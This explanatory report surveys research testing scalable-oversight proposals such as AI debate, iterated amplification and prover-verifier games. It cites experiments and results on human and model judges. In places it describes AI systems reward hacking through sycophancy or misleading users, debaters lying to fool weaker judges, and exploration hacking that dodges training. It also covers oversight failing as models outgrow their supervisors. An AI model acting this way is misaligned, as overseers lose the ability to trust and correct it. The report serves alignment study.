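# How formal alignment proposals have fared when tested on real models

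## What is a formal alignment proposal, and what counts as testing one?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users want. Many alignment methods came from experiments in which someone trained a model, found a fault and adjusted the training. A smaller group began as theory. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers worked out several ways to train or supervise AI systems far more capable than any that existed then, and justified them with a theorem, a game or an argument about learning. This report calls such methods formal proposals. The best known are debate, iterated amplification, market making and prover–verifier games. Language models are now capable enough for researchers to test whether the mathematics describes what happens in practice.

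### Rewarding work that nobody can fully check

All four proposals start from the difficulty of getting a training signal, a measure of how well the system did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge how well a car drives. But no program can score a transit system design or an economic policy, and no single person can understand enough of the problem to grade an attempt. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

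The usual way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model usually learns to predict those ratings, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. RLHF suits tasks that people can judge but not perform. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, where anyone can see whether the robot landed it, even though hardly anyone could control the joints by hand. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a language model.

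Either way, training pushes the model towards whatever the rater approves of, and the rater makes mistakes. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting those mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for a mess-free environment and disables its own vision so that it finds no messes. Language models can do this in subtler ways. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that raters tend to reward too highly, and adds that the problem gets worse when the judge (the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer) is weaker than the model it judges.

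The 2016 paper also used the name "scalable oversight" for the wider problem, though there the difficulty was mostly that people lacked the time to supervise everything. The cleaning robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the office about every object. By 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues), the term meant supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. This is a harder problem because the supervisor of a very capable model may get the answer wrong even with unlimited time, while the robot's owners know the right answer and are only too busy to give it for every object.

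### Games, and the proposals built on them

Debate, market making and prover–verifier games all respond to this by setting models against each other in a game. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. When researchers train models to debate, the judge's verdict determines their scores. Kenton and colleagues (2026) sample eight verdicts from their judge, and if six favour the model that gave the answer, that model gets 0.75 and its critic gets 0.25. The two scores add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change the best way to play. In self-play, a single model takes both sides and learns from both, as AlphaZero did with Go. One attraction is that each side always faces an opponent about as strong as itself.

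An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Irving and colleagues give an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, each name a holiday destination, and a judge can tell which of any two places is better. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob can name a better one and win, so she is only safe if she names the best place. The judge doesn't have to search the list of destinations, because the agents search it as they compete to win.

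Debate, which Irving and colleagues published in May 2018, has two copies of a model argue before a human judge and rewards the one the judge prefers. It relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would let honest arguments win.

In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues published that October, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The model then learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the model as M and the person working with its copies as Amp(M).

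*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes using two models. One predicts what a person will end up believing about a question, and the other, the adversary, looks for the argument that would move the person furthest from that prediction. When the predictions stop changing, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game between a powerful prover and a weaker verifier. The prover scores whenever the verifier outputs "yes", while the verifier scores only for being right. The verifier should learn to rely only on evidence it can check. For example, if the question is whether a picture contains a blue plus sign, the prover sends coordinates and the verifier checks that spot.

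### Four kinds of claim

Each of these proposals bundles several claims together, and two people who disagree about whether debate "works" may be disagreeing about different ones.

Claims about ideal play concern what perfect players could achieve. Irving and colleagues prove that, for every problem in a class called PSPACE, perfectly played debate yields the right answer with some judge of modest computing power. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (formally, memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question), however long it takes. That is almost certainly far more than such a judge could solve, or even check, alone.

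Their example is counting the primes below 2<sup>100</sup>, a number with 31 digits. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and after a hundred rounds they are down to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does only some arithmetic and one easy test. Alice's best move is to tell the truth at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

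Suppose a laboratory trains two models on this game, and the judge accepts false totals half the time. The trained Bob evidently did not always find the false half, so the experiment refutes the hope that this way of training produces a Bob who does. The theorem still holds because it assumes a Bob who always finds the false half, and only a mistake in the proof could overturn it.

Equilibrium claims concern which strategies the game rewards when both players play as well as they can and an actual judge scores them. One example is the conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. To test it, researchers can have one player argue honestly and the other lie, make both as strong as possible, and see who wins. If the liar keeps winning against the best honest play, the claim is false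 for that judge and those questions.

Small changes to the rules can remove a game's guarantees. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game that differ only in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. They wanted a verifier that is complete (some prover can always convince it of a true "yes") and sound (no prover can convince it of a false one). Reaching an equilibrium guarantees both properties in only two of the eight versions. When the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. When both commit at once, there is an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. These results are proofs about an idealised verifier, so experiments can't refute them. An equilibrium claim becomes testable when the verifier is a person or a trained model.

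Training claims concern whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights, gets close to the equilibrium. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models debate as a zero-sum game in which one player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts and the other's is one minus that probability. The player arguing for the correct answer can then always expect the larger payoff, and the paper offers this equilibrium result as a justification for training by self-play. The step is reasonable, but training does not find every strategy that would raise a player's payoff. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for want of practice, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in its alignment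 team's 2025 agenda that proofs about equilibria need separate evidence that training converges. One of the team's worries is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying out the behaviour that training would reinforce.

Judge claims concern what people, or the models standing in for them, can do. A judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the honest debater says. Or the dispute may come down to one inference about "free functors" in a proof thousands of pages long, and the judge may not know what a functor is. For iterated amplification, the question is whether people can split messy real-world problems into useful parts. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person and acknowledged that their experiments did not address this question.

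### A ladder of tests

The tests vary in realism. The least realistic use toy tasks, small artificial problems that show whether a method runs at all. Irving and colleagues had programs argue over handwritten digits by revealing a few pixels, and Christiano and colleagues used puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. In the next most realistic tests, people stand in for models. People can argue in ordinary language even when no model can, but they may be honest out of habit, so Irving and colleagues advise assigning sides at random to ensure that someone has to lie.

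In a prompted test, researchers instruct existing models to play the proposal's roles, without changing the models' weights. This takes little compute, but it differs considerably from what the proposals describe. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that debate theory gives guarantees only for debaters that have converged in training, and they treat their own prompted results as a proxy. Asking a model to lie is also somewhat artificial. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, acknowledge that such results assume current models can simulate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well".

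A trained test optimises the models to win the game, as most of the proposals intend. Training gives a capable model many chances to discover what the judge overlooks, so if reward hacking is going to occur, it should appear here. The highest level of testing is use in production, where a developer relies on the method to train or supervise a model that it releases. This level involves two further claims from UK AISI's sketch of the argument a developer would have to defend: that the system's behaviour stays similar after deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

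A lower rung can provide better evidence for some claims. For example, a study with human debaters and human judges is better evidence of what people can judge than a test that trains models but uses a small language model as the judge.

### Scoring an experiment

Scalable oversight is about systems that outperform their supervisors, and if nobody can check a system's answers, researchers can't tell whether an oversight method worked. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, the experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model using the oversight technique under study, without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, the task is translating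 between English and French, and the supervisors are fluent in only one of them.

Experts are expensive, so Bowman and colleagues replaced them with multiple-choice questions that already had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models. This version of sandwiching has a weak judge, a strong model and an answer key that neither of them sees. Researchers can put the judge at a disadvantage by choosing a smaller model as judge, or by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave their debaters, but not the judge, a calculator.

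Kenton and colleagues (2026) study uncheckable work using competition-style mathematics with known answers, though they acknowledge that anyone who had such answers would simply train on them. They use the answers for scoring, because they could not otherwise detect reward hacking, but keep them out of training in all but one reference run. In any experiment with an answer key, the tasks may be unrepresentative. UK AISI warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, which would hide how the methods fail. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and they only hypothesize that the same mechanism carries over to fuzzier domains.

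Researchers can also use an answer key to measure two things that are easily confused. One is judge accuracy, or how often the judge reaches the right verdict, and the other is model accuracy, or how often the model's own answers are right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show that judge accuracy can be high even when the judge provides no supervision. In their deliberately useless protocol, OpenTrust, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would have been more than 90% accurate.

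Their alternative is to measure how much an agent gains by arguing for the truth. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after an agent argues for it, and gives a false answer 0.6 after an agent argues for that. The gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the gain is zero.

A judge who errs at random can still train a good model, because random errors tend to cancel over many examples. But a judge with a single systematic blind spot may train a bad model if training leads the model to exploit it, even if the judge is right about nearly all of the model's present answers. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore track the reward, the model's accuracy, and the judge's agreement with the answer key (a correlation that is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesswork). If reward rises while accuracy falls, the model is reward hacking.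 A prompted test cannot produce that pattern because it doesn't train any model. It can only measure how well a judge handles the models as they already are.

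## Does listening to a debate help a judge find the right answer?

Irving and colleagues defined debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see the same question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The purpose of the game is to train the agents, so after training a developer can skip the debate and take the answer.

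Unlike in a school debate, an agent wins by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments, even if it leaves the others unanswered, and loses if it drops its own line of argument. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. But if Alice switches to Hawaii, she has admitted that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska, and Bob should win. These rules keep the debate on one line of argument, so it can be short.

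### One path through the tree

If a debate has ten turns and two possible statements at each turn, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible debates, of which the judge reads only one.

One debate can be enough because good players take the other 1,023 into account when they choose what to say. Whoever speaks last will pick a statement that wins the judge over, if there is one. The previous speaker can foresee this and avoids any statement that leaves the opponent a winning reply. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so Alice has a winning opening only if she can beat every line Bob might choose. If both play perfectly, the single debate gives the same result as a full search of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and see who probably plays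 better.

Complexity theory makes the argument exact. Suppose the human judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If Alice can give H evidence x, H can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If a second agent can then reply with y, H accepts Alice's side when some x convinces it whatever y is, which logicians write as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula, and most complexity theorists expect each addition to allow harder questions to be answered. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover all of PSPACE. This class includes perfect play at Go with a limit on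 the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided the description of each state stays reasonably small.

Optimal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, but the theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, while human judges bring their own abilities and prejudices. Irving and colleagues offer the complexity results only as analogies, since they don't expect practical learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE. Their hope for human judges depends on the separate, unproved claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a liar could keep producing plausible excuses until the turns ran out, the human judge would be fooled and the theorem would still hold.

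### Pixels and short stories

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues had programs argue about images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier trained to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, picked at random from those with ink. It was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole digit. One claimed the true label and the other committed to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each. The judge then chose whichever of the two labels fitted the six pixels better.

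With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. With four, it won on 85.2%, while the judge scored 48.2% when shown four random pixels. The test was harder for the honest player than a choice between two labels suggests, because the researchers played out all nine false labels for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit to one false label and could win by getting the judge to name any wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

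In this experiment, a search program chose the moves, with no training for either player. It simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so this test comes closest to optimal play of those described here. It is also the least like a conversation. Players could not lie about a pixel, and the liar won mostly on a few digits, for example by passing off a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let players reveal only pixels with ink. Without that rule, an honest player could have disproved the 9 by pointing to the empty space where its top stroke should be.

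The first tests with people and prose found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They paid writers to read the stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers each had 90 seconds with a story to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments had no clear effect, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

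The trouble may have been that neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes per judgement and kept only the better half of their judges. With the story and quotations alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17% and abstained on the rest. With arguments they were right 72.8% of the time, and with counter-arguments 72.2%. The differences were not statistically significant and gave no sign that debate helped.

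These baselines are demanding because the judges without arguments could still look at the story and had the best quotations that a writer for each side could find. The two studies therefore measured what persuasive prose adds to well-chosen evidence. The writers also composed their arguments in advance, so they could not respond to a particular judge's doubts.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed both conditions. Its judges never saw the story and could question the debaters after each round. The debaters, most of them competitive debaters from New York University, could quote the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could rely on them. The judges gave a probability for each answer and decided when to end the debate, losing 0.05 points for every extra round.

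For comparison, the researchers invented a baseline called consultancy, which most later studies have copied. A single expert is assigned the right or wrong answer by coin toss and argues for it while the judge asks questions. Judges were correct in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. Judges were also scored in a way that penalized misplaced confidence. A judge who declared 50% at the outset and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates, which is better than that, and −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse.

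When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used, rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments, and was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. By comparison, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

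This was the first positive result for debate on a realistic task, though a modest one. The researchers introduced consultancy several months into the data collection, and the pool of debaters changed during the study. They also acknowledge that there might be a dishonest strategy that their debaters never discovered. Honest students usually beat dishonest ones, but the claim about lying and refutation might not hold after millions of practice games.

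### Language models take over the debating

A few months later, models had become good enough. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question and again hid the story from the judge. The debaters were language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges were either models or people. Debates ran for three rounds, and the whole transcript was limited to 900 words so that no protocol had the advantage of supplying more text.

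| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive, which is the closest a test with prompted models can get to the effects of training. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. This is the best evidence in these studies that lying is harder than telling the truth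 in a debate, and it suggests that rewarding debaters for winning might be safe even though rewarding a lone consultant for being believed is not.

Khan and colleagues say that their finding depends on the judge being able to trust the quotations, which a program checked against the text. Without that check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and a judge who had never read the original would have no way to tell. They also used models that had already been trained to be honest, which may have made the dishonest debaters less effective.

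Judges in these studies had no prior opinion about the plot of an obscure story, but Irving and colleagues had worried about judges who hold on to existing opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on contested factual claims, with human judges and with language models instructed to adopt human personas. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, and the best combination, a persona judge whose debaters knew the persona, reached 78.5% accuracy. This is some reassurance about opinionated judges, although the comparison is again with consultancy.

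In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test, with nine tasks and about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four judges, three of them weaker models. On some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On the rest, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw the same question as the debaters, whose only advantage was greater ability.

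Debate beat consultancy on every task. Whether it also beat asking the judge to answer unaided depended on the task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small gain (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant one (p = 0.1). It made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and choosing the best of four arguments made no real difference.

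Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge arguments, so the comparison may have favoured the unaided judge. Training models to judge might change the result.

### Hidden text and forced lies

The 2024 results led to two objections to the earlier successes. The first is that debate had helped only by showing the judge parts of the hidden text. A judge who has never seen a story will do better after reading extracts from it, even if the arguments around them are poor.

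Much of the evidence suggests that debate helps a judge partly by supplying quotations from a text the judge can't see. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped but arguments did not. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, the clear gains over an unaided judge came when the article was hidden, and giving the judge the article beat every form of debate, even for the weakest judge. The jump from 48% to 76% in Khan's study therefore reflects the value of the quotations as well as the arguments.

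But consultants could quote the text too, so hidden text can't easily explain why debate beat consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, against 3.5%), yet their judges did worse. When the researchers read through the failures, they found that in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had good reason to quote it. Part of debate's benefit therefore seems to be that it brings the right passage to the judge's attention, which matters in any domain where there is a lot of evidence and the judge has little time.

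The second objection is that consultancy is too easy to beat, because the rules make the consultant argue for something false half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this rule to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. Kenton and colleagues, who used the same design, concede that it is probably a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defends the design by observing that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. This defence is only partial, because a real adviser isn't wrong half the time by design.

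One way to make the baseline fairer is to let the judge hear a separate consultant for each answer, without letting the consultants respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy (2024)* includes this comparison, using trained debaters. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. Letting the debaters respond to each other added nothing measurable on the easier questions and perhaps a few percentage points on the harder ones.

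The other way is to let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues did this by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have chosen itself. The model's choice was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. They selected debates in the same way, so that one debater defended its own choice and the other had to oppose it. Judges were then no more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. Judges of consultancies were usually right because they mostly believed the consultant, whose answer was usually correct.

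Judges of consultancies accepted the stronger model's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones, while judges of debates caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected some correct answers. For a training method, catching mistakes matters more than overall accuracy, because a judge who believes everything provides no supervision, as in the OpenTrust protocol.

### A fairer test, with nothing hidden

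Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to avoid both objections. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution, and no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. One model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy baseline was identical except that it had no critic.

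The experiment used 976 programming problems, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it exactly. Both sets have reliable answer keys. In each of the five pairs of models, the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems. The difference was large on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

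Their measure was macro-F1. Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge who approved everything would look fairly accurate. Macro-F1 penalizes this by averaging two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. For wrong answers, precision is the share of answers the judge called wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge called wrong. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

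The paper gives the gains. The scores behind them come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who rewrote it in June 2026. The last column shows how often the judge had done some checking of its own in the correct verdicts they reviewed.

| Task | Debater and judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points | Judge checked (consultancy, then debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
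| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles, and the true gain for the Opus pair could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. For the first pair, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as more robust, which is why their summary gives a range of 7 to 16 points.

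Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, the share of all cases in which the judge approved a wrong solution fell from 18.3% to 8.3%, while rejections of correct solutions stayed at around 1% or below. Approving wrong solutions is the error to avoid in training, because it rewards the reasoning that produced them.

### When a critic is worth having

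Elasky and colleagues tried to explain why three pairs benefited and the other two didn't. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at solving problems, so that advantage could not explain the split, although it might make a model a useful critic, even of its own work.

Their explanation is that a critic helps only if it is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs. In the other two, the critic was either no better than the judge or better by less than a point, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken.

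One programming problem in the transcripts asks for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the Qwen judge re-ran the sample cases from the problem statement, found that they worked, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct lower bound, the judge worked through a new three-node case, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 when the input had asked for less, and rejected the program.

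In another problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic pointed to that input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks in which it wrongly described the program as having a special rule for 0, then approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues warn that this explanation is only a hypothesis, because they tested just five pairs. They can't separate its two halves, which always succeeded or failed together in their data. Nor can they fully separate either half from general ability, since the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The null results also don't rule out a real gain of up to about 3 points in one pair and 5 in the other.

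There are further reasons for caution about the second condition. The figures for checking come from a single language model's reading of the transcripts, and the researchers did not compare its labels with a human's. In a later post, they also conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from a judge rubber-stamping a critic who knows better. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong, though some of that drop is probably because problems that defeat the critic are harder.

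That is a good outcome if the critic is trustworthy, but debate is supposed to work even when the critic isn't. These experiments didn't reward the critic for deceiving the judge, and the proposer and critic could both win. One commenter on the post said this made the method a "scaffolded grader" and that tests of scalable oversight need opponents who are really trying to beat each other. The authors agreed that their game was non-adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games. The experiments show that a second opinion can help a weaker judge even when nothing is hidden, but they provide no evidence for or against the claim about lying and refutation.

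The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it penalises a judge that leans towards approval. The authors responded by reporting plain accuracy, which debate raised by 10.8 points for the Gemini pair, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. All three gains were significant, though smaller than the gains in macro-F1. The other two pairs showed no significant change on code.

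The choice of baseline makes more difference. The June post adds competition mathematics, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. For one of these, the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the consultant's advocacy had lowered its score and debate recovered almost all of that loss. On puzzles and code, debate also beat the solution-only baseline for the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen pairs, by 15 to 19 points.

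### What rebuttals were for

In the successful pairs, all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues deleted the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those with rebuttals, and the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. They recommend the shorter version as a more efficient way to label answers, and leave open whether rebuttals might be useful in training.

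Parrish and colleagues also found no benefit from adding counter-arguments. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one, consistent with Khan and colleagues' earlier result on reading questions. Only the human debates hint at a benefit. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts there, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

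This is awkward for the theory. A solution followed by one criticism corresponds to the formula with a single "there is" and a single "for every". The step up to PSPACE, and the argument that a judge can follow one path through an enormous tree, depend on debates with many turns that each narrow the dispute. Irving and colleagues expected the players to continue until they reached a point simple enough for the judge to settle alone. The language-model debaters in these studies mostly restated their cases, and the judges weighed the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues note that the original proposal was stricter than theirs in this respect. Perhaps prompted models don't know how to use the extra turns but would learn to if winning depended on it, or perhaps the test problems are simple enough for one good objection to settle them. In either case, none of the results here depend on the part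 of the theorem that makes debate more powerful than a single review.

### Wider gaps between judge and debater

Elasky and colleagues also tried a stronger judge on the larger Qwen pair's programming problems, using the 122B model to judge debates between copies of itself. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt as well it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The debate score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 in all these versions, while the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.820. A critic had brought the weaker judge up to about the level the stronger one could reach without a critic, which is encouraging because weak judges are the ones that need help.

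Debate may not keep working as the gap in ability widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a contest between players of unequal ability and measured how the result changed with general capability. They used Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, in which a 400-point lead normally means winning about ten games in eleven. They compared debate with the party game Mafia, a wargame, and a game of spotting a backdoor hidden in code. They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where each trusted model oversees a stronger one that becomes the trusted model for the next step.

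At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the wargame. Debate did much better than the other three, but a developer could hardly rely on a method that fails about half the time. All four rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

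## Does training models to win debates make their answers more accurate?

The prompted and human debates show how well a judge copes with debaters who aren't being trained by the debates. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, so the central test of their proposal is whether training a model to win debates makes its answers more accurate.

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, training would lead both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They hoped gradient descent would get close to that equilibrium and stay there, producing models about as strong as those trained with no safety measures.

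### Practice on hidden stories

The first encouraging result came in 2024 from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, in which researchers trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

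At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers played the debate out from both to see how confident the judge became in that side. Training then made the more successful speech more likely, to a degree that depended on the difference in the judge's confidence. If the judge's confidence was r₁ after one speech and r₂ after the other, the model was trained to prefer the first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−7(r₁ − r₂)</sup>). This probability is about 80% for confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and 50% for equal confidences.

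The debater won 31% of its debates against earlier and later versions of itself before self-play training and 67% after it. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it heard the fully trained debaters argue both sides (p < 10<sup>−6</sup>). Consultants also learned to persuade the judge, which sided with them 36% of the time before self-play and 50% after it, but its verdicts became no more accurate.

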